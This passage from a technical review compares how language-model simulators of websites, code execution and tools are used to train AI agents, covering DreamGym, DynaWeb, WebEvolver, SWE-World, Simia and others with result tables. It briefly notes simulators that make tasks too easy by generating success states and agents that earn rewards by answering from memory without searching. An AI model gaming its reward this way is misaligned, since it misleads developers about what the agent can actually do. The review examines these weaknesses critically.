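price = 25                   {"balance": .., "price": 25}
balance = balance - price    {"balance": 35, "price": ..}
```

The two dots mark an unchanged value, so the format tracks every variable but writes out only the changes. Unlike a web simulator, the model does not have to search the history for the balance. But the records cover only a function's own variables, so if the function also reduced the stock count in the shop's database, that change would not appear.

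The team added 3 million trajectories of agents fixing bugs and writing missing code, and tested each kind of data on a smaller model. Execution records, which show what each line of code does, raised the model's accuracy at predicting a program's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. But its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, stayed at about 18%. Adding the agents' trajectories raised that rate to 22.1%.

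*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the finished model goes wrong. Long programs can produce records too long to fit in an answer. The model also has trouble with text. It made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data, though the test had only ten examples of each type. On chains of text operations, its accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. Rahmani attributes this to how text is split into tokens. The same characters can become different tokens depending on what surrounds them, and the model then fails to find text that is there. This weakness matters more for a simulated shop than for a calculator, because web pages consist mostly of text.

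Rahmani also found that on long programs, the model usually failed by writing down the wrong next command, after which all the later values were wrong. More encouragingly, when Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model still had 90% of the final values right after 128 steps. A simulator for training agents is in a similar position, because the agent supplies the actions.

### Filling in a page in any order

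All of these simulators write from left to right. Suppose a developer wants a confirmation page for a next-day order, and the simulator writes "Delivery: standard, free, arrives tomorrow". It wrote "standard, free" before it reached the arrival date, so it could not go back and change the delivery type. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. It can write "tomorrow" first and then fill in "express" and "$5" to match.

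To train such a model, developers hide a random share τ of the tokens in a real response and have it recover them. Deshpande, at the company Patronus AI, gives the loss, slightly simplified here, as:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \log p\big(x_k \mid x_\tau,\ \text{history}\big)\right]$$

Here $x_k$ is the correct token at a hidden position k, and $x_\tau$ is the response with its gaps. Dividing by τ keeps responses with many gaps from dominating the training. The models in the study fill in one block of text at a time, so they can choose the order only within a block.

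Deshpande trained diffusion models and ordinary language models on the same 239,403 trajectories. On new examples from the training environments, SDAR-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.98 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles real ones. The best ordinary model, more than four times as large, scored 0.93. But on API-Bank, a set of tools absent from the training data, SDAR-8B scored 0.77, while the ordinary model it was built from scored 0.84.

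Diffusion models also produced more varied responses. This helps because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task that all get the same reward, which happened in 47% of groups with an ordinary simulator and 35% with SDAR-8B. Deshpande trained three small agents for three environments that neither simulator was trained on. In all nine cases, the agent did better after training in SDAR-8B than in the ordinary simulator, by an average of 5.3 percentage points. One agent's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 5.7% to 53.6% with SDAR-8B, but it reached about 48% with the ordinary simulator, so most of that gain did not depend on diffusion.

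Reading in both directions may not explain the lead either. WeDLM-8B, another diffusion model, reads only the text to its left, yet it beat the ordinary model with the same origin on 11 of 12 measures. The diffusion models also varied in speed, with response times from 0.68 to 1.8 times those of an ordinary model that answers without reasoning.

The two kinds of simulator make different mistakes. The diffusion model, SDAR-8B, referred to things that did not exist in the environment in 3.9% of turns, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary simulator. But it corrupted unique identifiers, such as order numbers, in 2.9% of turns, compared with 0.6%, and more often repeated a page of results when the agent asked for the next one. After one tool error, it tended to keep returning errors. Both simulators became less accurate over long sessions. In the first five turns, about 96% to 97% of responses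 passed an automatic check of the state. After turn 25, the rate was 91.7% for SDAR-8B and 89.4% for the ordinary simulator.

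## Do agents trained in a language-model simulator succeed in the real environment?

Agents that practise in a language-model simulator usually do better in the real environment, sometimes several times better. Whether they outperform agents trained in the real environment is harder to judge, because the real-environment training in these comparisons was often weak. The experiments also differ in how closely they tie the simulator to the agent. Some teams use the simulator once, to generate rollouts for the agent to copy. Others have it respond to every action during RL, and one team retrained its simulator as the agent improved.

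### Copying simulated rollouts

In supervised fine-tuning, the agent sees each page of a finished rollout and learns to produce the action that came next. The agents trained with WebWorld learned this way. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, which produces such rollouts using GPT-4o-mini and a series of prompts. After a search for kettles, for example, the model writes a one-line summary of the next page, then a free-form description of its contents, then its accessibility tree. Ordinary code handles typing, scrolling and going back.

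GPT-4o-mini also acts as a teacher that explores the simulated pages without an assigned task. The teacher picks a small goal that suits the page, such as finding a product, carries it out and picks another. Afterwards, the model writes an instruction that matches what the teacher did. The team collected about 2,000 web rollouts this way, averaging 3.3 steps and costing about two cents each.

Training on these rollouts raised the success rate of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, from 2.34% to 6.28% on WebArena (from 19 to 51 of 812 tasks). When Wang and colleagues trained the agent on a similar number of rollouts from the real WebArena sites, it reached only 4.31% (35 tasks). They explain that searches on the real sites often found nothing and that some pages required a login. In a simulated shop, a search can always find the product. But the difference is only 16 tasks, and some of it may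 be luck. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, simulated rollouts raised the success rate of Qwen-2.5-7B from 0% to 8.6%. The paper gives two scores for training on rollouts from AndroidWorld itself, 4.7% and 9.1%, so it isn't clear which method did better there.

The team also tested a version that retrieves real recordings. With 1,647 recorded steps from WebArena, the trained agent's success rate was 6.40%, one more task than without retrieval. With 683 recorded steps from AndroidWorld, it was 12.9%. On WebArena, the teacher's small goals mattered far more than retrieval. Without them, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements, and the trained agent's success rate fell to 1.72%, below that of the untrained model.

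Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, used a simulator for something a real shop doesn't allow, which is going back to the checkout page after placing an order and trying something else. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible actions. At each page it tries at least three actions, the simulator predicts the resulting pages, and GPT-4 scores them. To decide where to continue, the search calculates for each action C:

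$$U_C = v_C + \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}$$

Here $v_C$ is the action's average score so far, $n_C$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, $n_P$ is the number of times it has visited the page where the action starts, and ε sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a shop's home page ten times. From there it has looked up kettles seven times, with an average score of 0.6, and opened the sale page twice, with an average of 0.5. With ε at 0.5, looking up kettles comes to 0.89 and opening the sale page to 1.04, so the search chooses the sale page.

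The search stores each simulated page under its web address and reuses the page if another branch reaches the same address. This keeps the simulated site consistent, but it can cause errors when a page's content changes. For example, a cart page keeps the same address after the agent adds a kettle, so the stored copy may still show an empty cart.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 rollouts from these trees. Some rollouts went directly to the goal, and others included a wrong step followed by a step back. On WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 WebArena tasks, the agent had a success rate of 14.93%. The same model trained on 7,400 real rollouts from OS-Genesis, another data-collection method, reached 11.19%. These rates correspond to 20 and 15 successes on the 134 tasks that don't involve the map site.

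But before it saw any rollouts, the WebSynthesis agent had trained on about 15,000 examples of what real WebArena pages contain and how they change. When Gao and colleagues gave the OS-Genesis agent the same initial training, it also reached 14.93%. Without that training, the WebSynthesis agent reached 9.70%, slightly less than the OS-Genesis agent. The simulated rollouts were therefore about as useful as nearly twice as many real ones, but the experiment doesn't show that they were better overall. The abstract of a later version, *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reports that simulated rollouts beat real ones on three benchmarks.

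### DreamGym: a simulator that responds to every action

An agent trained on a fixed set of rollouts learns from what a teacher did, including on pages the agent would never reach by itself. In RL, the agent makes its own mistakes and the simulator has to respond to them. DreamGym supports RL with a simulator that reasons before it predicts, a store of past experience and a generator of new tasks.

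The simulator is Llama-3.1-8B. For each step in a set of real recordings, another language model wrote an explanation $R^*$ of why the action led to the next page. Chen and colleagues then trained the simulator to produce both the explanation and the page:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(R^* \mid c) \;-\; \log P(o_{t+1} \mid R^*, c)$$

The context c contains the current page, the action, the history and the retrieved examples. When in use, the simulator also receives the agent's task. It outputs a list of page elements, without code or layout, and gives a reward of 1 only at the end of a successful rollout.

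Showing the simulator the task helps it grade the result, but may also lead it to generate pages that make the task too easy. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a message from April 2023 in a project's change history, and the agent clicks a badge that shows the total number of changes. The simulator generates reasoning that this is the "intended action" and should therefore lead to a successful state, then produces a list that includes changes from April 2023. On the real site, the badge might have opened a page less useful for the task.

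Before each prediction, the simulator uses similar examples from a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience. The buffer starts with real recordings, and DreamGym adds new simulated rollouts during training so that the examples match the agent's current behavior. Adding simulated rollouts could let a mistake spread. If the simulated shop accepts an order without an address, a later prediction may use that order as an example.

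The task generator writes variations of tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For n attempts with rewards $r_i$ and average reward $\bar r$, it calculates the value of a task as:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

If the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts at buying a kettle, the variance of its rewards is 0.25, the highest possible. With two successes it is about 0.19, and with none or eight it is 0. Choosing tasks with high variance also avoids groups with equal rewards, which GRPO can't use. DreamGym limits the share of generated tasks in each round so that training still includes the original tasks. Chen and colleagues take a mixture of successes and failures as a sign that a task is possible, but it shows only that the task is possible in the simulator. A simulated shop might let the agent buy gift wrapping that the real shop doesn't sell.

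### What DreamGym's agents achieved

Chen and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using both GRPO and PPO. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three models. "Then real" means the agent trained in DreamGym and then in the real environment.

| Training | Agent's real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, real | 80,000 | 62.1–66.1% | 65.3–79.8% | 6.1–7.3% |
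| GRPO, DreamGym | 0 | 59.3–68.3% | 62.1–71.0% | 9.1–13.3% |
| GRPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 70.5–75.0% | 65.0–82.4% | 9.7–13.9% |
| PPO, real | 80,000 | 59.9–68.1% | 47.0–81.1% | 4.8–7.3% |
| PPO, DreamGym | 0 | 58.1–65.0% | 40.5–72.7% | 10.0–14.5% |
| PPO, DreamGym then real | 5,000 | 63.9–73.7% | 49.1–79.9% | 10.9–13.9% |

On WebShop, agents trained in DreamGym and agents trained in the real environment differed by less than two percentage points on average. On ALFWorld, the agents trained in DreamGym did worse in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average, although Chen and colleagues describe those results as "on par" too. Supervised fine-tuning alone, on 20,000 recorded steps, did about as well on ALFWorld as GRPO in DreamGym. On WebShop it reached only 32.0% to 35.1%, far below RL in DreamGym.

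On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained in the simulator and then briefly in the real environment beat agents trained only in the real environment in nine of twelve comparisons, while taking a sixteenth as many steps in the real environment. On WebArena-Lite, adding the real training made little consistent difference.

The zeros in the table count only the agent's own steps. The simulator had learned from 3,600 real rollouts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, so the saving over 80,000 is smaller than it looks. But recordings are easier to obtain than live practice. For WebArena, the team took many of them from the best agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They set aside 165 WebArena tasks for testing but don't state whether they removed the leaderboard agents' attempts at those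 tasks from the simulator's training data. For WebShop, they did exclude the test tasks.

All three of the components they tested contributed:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without the replay buffer | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without reasoning in the simulator | 55.8% | 7.3% |
| Without generated tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |

On WebArena-Lite, removing either the reasoning or the generated tasks lowered the score to that of the best baseline. GPT-4o graded 100 rollouts and found that the simulator drifted off topic without the history and made up more facts without reasoning. On WebShop, agents passed 50% even when the simulator had learned from only 10,000 steps of its training data. The paper also proves a lower bound on improvement in the real environment, and this bound depends on the simulator's errors.

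### Was the real WebArena unusable?

The ICLR 2026 paper's table shows WebArena success rates of 9.1% to 14.5% for the three models trained with DreamGym, although its text describes rates "exceeding 30%" for all three. The abstract's claim that DreamGym beats the baselines by over 30% is correct as a relative gain, which is 37% in the closest case (10.0% against 7.3%). The agents completed about 15 to 24 of the 165 tasks, compared with 8 to 12 for the baselines.

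Other teams had already used RL on WebArena, although Chen and colleagues also call DreamGym "the only viable approach" to it. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) used the same division of tasks, with 647 for RL on WebArena itself and 165 for testing. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trained 8- and 12-billion-parameter models in WebArena-Lite and ran two older RL methods, WebRL and DigiRL, for comparison. Ding and colleagues measured a WebRL agent built on Llama-3.1-8B at 26.7% on WebArena, while the same base model reached at most 10.9% with DreamGym. The two scores come from different sets of WebArena tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

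A more plausible explanation is how the agents were trained before RL. *WebAgent-R1* first trained its agents to copy 9,460 recorded rollouts, and *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also fine-tuned its agents before RL. Chen and colleagues describe their real-environment runs as "zero-shot", which suggests that their agents started RL without such training. Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning succeeds at about 4% of WebArena tasks. If every task had that chance of success, only about 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and the rest would give GRPO no training signal. At a starting success rate of 20%, 83% of groups would contain a success.

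DreamGym's result on WebArena-Lite is good evidence that a simulator can help a weak agent whose training in the real environment has stalled. The real training in this case used four browser sessions and some of its grades were wrong, so the result doesn't show that simulated practice is better than real practice that works.

### DynaWeb: starting from a better agent

Ding and colleagues began with NNetNav, a Llama-3.1-8B agent that other researchers had fine-tuned on web rollouts. To build the simulator, they took GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about fifteen times as large as the agent, and trained it on NNetNav's recordings to describe how each action changes the page. They made one version for WebArena and one for live websites.

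The simulated rollouts last at most five steps, and a language model grades each one 1 or 0. The team replaces a random half of these rollouts with expert ones from NNetNav's recordings. The agent learns from the mixture through Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which maximises:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big), \qquad s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

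G is the number of rollouts in the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout i, and $y_i$ is all the text the agent wrote during it. The ratio $s_i$ compares how likely the new and old policies are to write that text, averaged over its tokens. If an update makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, the whole text becomes about seven times as likely, but $s_i$ is only 1.01. Once $s_i$ leaves a narrow range around 1, clipping removes the incentive to move it further from 1. GRPO usually calculates a ratio for each token. A single ratio for the whole rollout fits web tasks better, because the agent gets one reward, at the end.

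The formula assumes that the old policy generated all the rollouts, which isn't true of the expert ones. If an expert rollout succeeds and the simulated ones fail, the update pushes the agent to imitate the expert, much as fine-tuning would. This makes it hard to tell how much of DynaWeb's improvement came from the simulator. The expert half was important, since training on simulated rollouts alone tended to leave agents worse than fine-tuning did.

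| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, before RL | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| RL with an untrained simulator | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 35.4% |

The WebArena scores are averages over five sites, and the WebVoyager scores are averages over tasks on 13 live websites, with each site counting equally. For NNetNav and WebRL, the WebVoyager averages are calculated here from the scores for each site.

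The untrained simulator was GPT-oss-120b without training on the web recordings. Practising in it helped on WebArena but had almost no effect on live sites. UI-Simulator's simulator had no such training either, but it only had to provide plausible pages for a teacher to explore, and the agent started from a success rate of just 2.34%. The NNetNav agent had already learned the basics, so it probably needed a simulator that got the details right.

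The results also varied by site. The success rate rose from 24.5% to 43.8% on Amazon but fell from 14.1% to 11.2% on GitHub. Ding and colleagues suggest that sites such as GitHub are difficult for a simulator limited to five steps because they need longer plans and their pages change quickly.

DynaWeb's lead over WebRL is the best evidence so far that a simulator can compete with real practice on WebArena. But Ding and colleagues ran WebRL offline, collecting all the real rollouts before training on them. In the original method, the agent keeps practising as it learns, and new tasks are generated from its failures, so this comparison may underestimate WebRL.

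### WebEvolver: retraining the simulator with the agent

As an agent improves, it reaches pages that its simulator has never seen. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, dealt with this by training both on the same new data. They used Llama-3.3-70B for the agent and for the simulator:

1. The agent attempts 1,516 tasks on real websites.
2. The original language model judges the attempts, and the team keeps the successful ones.
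3. The agent trains to repeat the successful actions, while the simulator trains to predict the pages that followed them.
4. The improved agent attempts the tasks again, and both train on the enlarged set of successes.
5. The agent then practises in the simulator, in rollouts of up to seven steps, on tasks it had failed on the real sites. The simulated rollouts that the judge accepts join the real ones for a final round of fine-tuning.

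Practice on real websites alone raised the agent's success rate on 473 WebVoyager tasks from 32.98% to 38.68% in the first round, but two more rounds made little difference. Adding simulated rollouts raised it to 42.49%, or about 18 more tasks than real practice alone. Adding rollouts that a language model wrote without a simulator raised it to only 38.98%, so extra synthetic data was not enough by itself. Predicting the page after each action seems to have made the simulated rollouts more useful.

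The paper's "10% performance gain" is a relative increase, equal to 3.8 percentage points. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, the score rose from 16.98% after the last round of practice in the real environment to 22.64%, a difference of only three tasks out of 53.

Retraining improved the simulator. GPT-4o's overall rating of its pages rose from 38.8% for the original model to 43.2% after the first round and 51.8% after the second. Many of the pages were still wrong, but Fang and colleagues argue that this matters little in training because the agent has to learn to choose actions, not predict pages. They also suggest that invented content adds useful variety. Their argument is plausible for a wrong product name in a list of search results, since the agent still has to pick the right link, but less plausible for a checkout page that accepts an order without an address.

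In one example, the simulator correctly produced the options in GitHub's sorting menu, although its training recordings never included a click on that menu. The model had presumably learned about GitHub from its general training, which would have included much less about a small company's ordering system.

### SWE-World: simulating only what is expensive

A programming agent can use a more limited simulator, because much of its environment takes almost no computation to run. Suppose the agent has to fix a bug that makes the kettle shop's software charge customers twice. It reads and edits files, which it can do on any computer, and runs the program, which usually requires Docker.

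*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates only the running of code. The agent reads and edits real files, so the simulator can't invent a file or lose a change. When the agent runs the program, a language model trained on recordings of agents working in Docker predicts the output and any error messages. When the agent submits its fix, a second model writes a test report and then gives a reward of 1 if every required test would pass.

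Supervised fine-tuning with this simulated feedback raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and RL in the simulator raised it to 55.0%. Most of the gain came from copying rollouts. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached 25.6% after fine-tuning and 30.0% after RL. Sun and colleagues describe the results as comparable to or better than those from training with real execution.

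Both simulator models have access to the correct fix, but the agent does not. This makes simulation much easier, because the models can compare the agent's code with a known answer. The approach works for training on old bugs that someone has already fixed, but nobody has the correct fix for a new one. The paper's highest score, 68.2%, comes from having the second model choose among eight attempts at each task. If that model had access to the correct fixes while choosing, the score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an open bug.

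### Small models and familiar sites

Most of the web agents in these experiments were small and rarely succeeded before training, so they could improve by learning easy things. Fang and colleagues attribute their agent's first improvement, which came from practice in the real environment, to following the required output format more reliably and becoming familiar with the tasks. An agent could learn the format even from simulated pages full of errors. A stronger agent fails for other reasons, such as overlooking a delivery condition, and can learn to avoid that mistake only if the simulator represents the condition correctly. The results for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are therefore a poor guide to how much simulated practice would help a much stronger agent.

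Most of the simulators also learned from recordings of the same sites or benchmarks on which the agents were later tested. UI-Simulator without retrieval is the main exception, and the agent trained in it completed 51 of 812 tasks. Chen and colleagues tested whether skills carry over from one environment to another. Agents that practised in simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than agents fine-tuned on WebArena recordings, and the same was true in the other direction. But the performance of agents that had practised on simulated websites dropped sharply on the household tasks in ALFWorld.

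## Can a simulator teach better than the real environment?

In a few experiments, agents that practised in a simulator outperformed agents that practised in the real environment for a similar number of training steps. The usual explanation is that a simulator can be useful without copying reality exactly. A real shop may time out on one order in a thousand, so an agent that practises there rarely learns to check whether an order went through before placing it again. A developer can make a simulated shop time out on one order in four, show only half of a list until the agent asks for the rest, or sell the last kettle to another customer during checkout. Like DreamGym's choice of tasks, such changes can also keep the agent's success rate in the middle range, where an agent trained with GRPO learns most.

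### Steering a simulator with written instructions

Language models follow instructions, so a developer can change a simulated environment by describing the change. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trains agents to search without using a search engine. A language model writes the search results, and one word in its prompt, "useful" or "noisy", determines whether they help. Noisy results become more likely as training goes on:

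$$p(x) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,\frac{b^{x} - 1}{b - 1}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of noisy results after a fraction $x$ of training, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its values at the start and end, and $b$ controls how late the increase comes. If $b$ is 4 and the probability rises from 0 to 50%, it is about 17% halfway through training and 30% three quarters of the way through.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses longer instructions. The simulator's prompt describes the software and the available actions, usually with a starting state, and can end with a "simulation instruction". One instruction describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs a large package, the download should finish, but unpacking should fail with a "no space left" error. If the agent then investigates, it should find the downloaded file still in the cache and the disk full. The instruction therefore changes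 a series of responses, which have to be consistent with each other.

### Errors and missing results on demand

The Qwen team tested controlled simulation on agents that call tools through MCP. It began with tasks that strong models had completed on real MCP servers. From each successful session, it wrote a prompt describing the tools, the hidden contents of databases and how the simulator should respond at each turn. The instructions could call for temporary errors, results spread over several pages, or a batch operation that fails for some items. After RL in the simulator, the agents took two tests on real software, with tasks that were not in the training data:

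| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated RL | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Practice without the instructions made little difference, and the agent's score on Tool Decathlon fell slightly. After practice with the instructions, the agent completed about 16 more of MCPMark's 127 tasks than before the practice. Most of the gain came from tasks involving files, databases and the note-taking service Notion, while the score on GitHub tasks stayed at 17.4%.

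But besides adding difficulty, the instructions specified the format of the responses and the final state that would count as success. The paper attributes the failure of uncontrolled simulation to a simulator that lacked the information about the environment it needed to respond accurately. The controlled simulator may therefore have taught better partly because it was more accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the added errors.

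### Invented worlds

A search agent can earn its reward without searching if the language model learned the answer in earlier training, as it would have for a question about the capital of Australia. The Qwen team prevented this by inventing the facts. In one example, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator generates matching news articles and population records. The agent has to search because these facts couldn't have been in its earlier training.

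Simulating fictional websites instead of real ones also makes the agent less likely to learn false facts about the world. If a simulator makes up a plausible population for a real town, the agent may learn it as fact, but a made-up population for a Martian settlement is much less likely to mislead it later.

The team built 1,000 such worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. It patterned the databases on real documents and had a language model fill them with invented entries, such as a 2029 smartphone ranking that lists nonexistent phones from real brands. Database queries then produced the correct answers, and a language model wrote questions to fit them. Each question therefore has a definite answer, even though the simulator generates the web pages on the fly.

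The agents then took WideSearch, a test with 200 tasks that require collecting facts from the real web into a table. Its main score, item F1, combines precision P, the share of the agent's entries that are correct, with recall R, the share of the required entries that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a complete table of kettles has 100 entries and the agent fills in 60, 45 of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 45%, and F1 is about 56%.

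Training in the invented worlds raised the item F1 of a 35-billion-parameter agent from 34.02 to 50.31 and its score for whole rows from 13.72 to 24.21. An agent with 397 billion parameters started at 70.11 and reached 73.98. The agents never used a real search engine during this training, so they presumably learned how to search: rewording queries, comparing sources and combining partial results.

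### Simulated search against a live search engine

The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine and compared the two runs over the first 60 training steps. The agent trained in simulation reached an item F1 of 50.3, versus 45.6 for the agent trained with live search. The paper describes the simulated run as matching or slightly exceeding the live one throughout, so the lead was small for at least part of that period.

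Both agents also learned to make fewer searches, from about 5 per task down to 3.5. But the agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to opening 4, while the agent trained on the live engine went down to 1.5. The cause was an instruction that the simulator's search results should "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open a page to get the answer. Real search results often contained enough information already.

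Opening more pages, a habit the agent learned in the simulator, probably helped on WideSearch, where a missing detail leaves a gap in the table. The same habit would waste time when a search result already answers the question, so the agent might do less well on a test that rewards speed.

The two agents must also have practised on different questions, because the team had checked that its invented facts were not on the real web. The agent using the live search engine may have earned some rewards by answering from memory, which was impossible in the invented worlds. The two runs therefore differed in their questions and search results as well as in whether they used a simulator. Sixty steps are also too few to show whether the live run would have caught up.

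*SearchGym* (2026) reports a similar advantage. Its agent, trained in a simulated search environment, beat ASearcher, an agent trained on the real web, by 3.89 percentage points on the GAIA benchmark and 17 on xbench-DeepSearch. It also used 37% fewer searches. But ASearcher was trained with a different method, so the difference may have little to do with the training environment.

### How much the simulator itself matters

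Another Qwen team experiment used the same method and changed only the simulator. It used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle email, calendars, files and browser tasks. The simulator's training data included nothing from OpenClaw. The team extracted the starting state and the user's request from each of a small number of real sessions, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. For each task, it generated a list of conditions the final result had to meet. The agent trained for up to 50 turns per task.

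| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The specialised simulator brought gains of 4.3 and 7.1 points, while the general model brought almost none. DynaWeb's untrained simulator also made almost no difference on live websites. A simulator can evidently be useful even if the world it describes doesn't exist, but its responses have to follow from the agent's actions as real software's would. The paper describes detailed starting states for the OpenClaw environments but no injected errors, which suggests that simulated practice can help without deliberately added difficulties. The experiment didn't include an agent trained in real OpenClaw environments for comparison.

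### Simia and the more helpful error message

The most direct comparison with a real environment comes from Simia, an earlier system by researchers at Microsoft and two universities. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. The researchers first fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on simulated rollouts. They then trained it for 64 steps of GRPO on tasks that need one program, either in the real OfficeBench or in a simulation by OpenAI's o4-mini, which also graded the simulated attempts. The test tasks needed two or three programs.

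| Training | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then RL in the real OfficeBench | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then RL in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulator's lead is 3.9 percentage points in the first group and 5.9 in the second. Most of the paper's OfficeBench scores are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks. If those were the sizes, the lead would be about two tasks and three tasks, respectively.

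One of the paper's examples suggests a reason for the lead. When an action failed, the real OfficeBench returned a short, fixed message. The simulator explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent then corrected its plan. Such explanations make the simulated environment easier to learn from instead of adding difficulties. A programmer could get the same effect by writing better error messages for the real OfficeBench, at least for failures they can anticipate.

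Li, Inan and colleagues present Simia as a way to simulate environments without access to their data. For the OfficeBench experiment, however, the simulator's prompt included each task's data. This probably made its responses more accurate, and it means the result doesn't show what a simulator could do for an office system whose data isn't available.

The paper also compared fine-tuning on equal numbers of real and simulated rollouts. Simulated rollouts produced about the same results as real ones on OfficeBench and another set of benchmarks, and better results on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The larger gains came from generating many more simulated rollouts than the team had real ones.

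### The same difficulties in real software

A developer can also add difficulties to software that really runs. For example, a small program between the agent and an online shop can sometimes replace the shop's response with an error or cut it short. The shop's database still records what happened, so a checker can grade the result reliably. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly changes the user's request, the available tools or their output, while keeping a known correct action for the checker to grade against.

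The idea resembles domain randomisation in robotics, in which a robot practises with randomly varied friction, weights and lighting so that it can cope with the real values. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a 3-billion-parameter agent by adding typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions to its training data. The training included no errors from running tools, yet it reduced the drop in performance caused by such errors by about 27%. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks was almost the same, at 64.3% compared with 63.8% for ordinary training.

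Two studies trained agents with and without disturbances in environments that run as code. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, used smaller Qwen models. Both added unclear user requests and faulty tool responses, gradually increasing the difficulty as the agent improved. Some of their success rates, in percent, are:

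| Model and test | Normal test: ordinary training | Normal test: disturbed training | Disturbed test: ordinary training | Disturbed test: disturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6 | 29.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| LongCat, τ²-bench | 87.1 | 88.2 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, VitaBench deliveries | 21.3 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, VitaBench deliveries | 27.3 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 28.8 |

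Training with disturbances helped a great deal when the test also included them, but only a little when it did not. Across Chen, Cai and colleagues' normal tests, it improved scores by 0.5 to 3 points over the same algorithm trained without disturbances.

The amount and arrangement of the disturbances also matter. Chen, Cai and colleagues disturbed at most half of the attempts at each task and compared disturbed attempts only with each other when calculating advantages. They made the disturbances harder only when the success rates of normal and disturbed attempts were within 5 percentage points of each other. When they disturbed every attempt, the smaller model's score on normal deliveries fell to 14.8%, hardly above the 13.8% it had before RL. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, inserted a single "tool not available"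 message at random in a travel-planning task. Failure rates of up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% the agent performed clearly worse on the normal test.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) controlled how the agent had to respond to each failure. In some episodes it could try again, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest it could only stop and refer the problem to someone else. RL raised a small agent's success rate under failures from 20.1% to 26.4% and left its normal performance almost unchanged, at 64.5% compared with 64.3%. Giving the untrained agent written notes on how to recover from each kind of failure worked better, raising its success rate under failures to 36.9%. Developers may therefore not need extra training for some rare errors.

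Real software can also supply more realistic errors. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 24,510 error messages from agents' sessions on nine benchmarks, sorted them into eight types and inserted such errors into environments that run as code. They did this partly because language-model simulators such as Simia can make up feedback.

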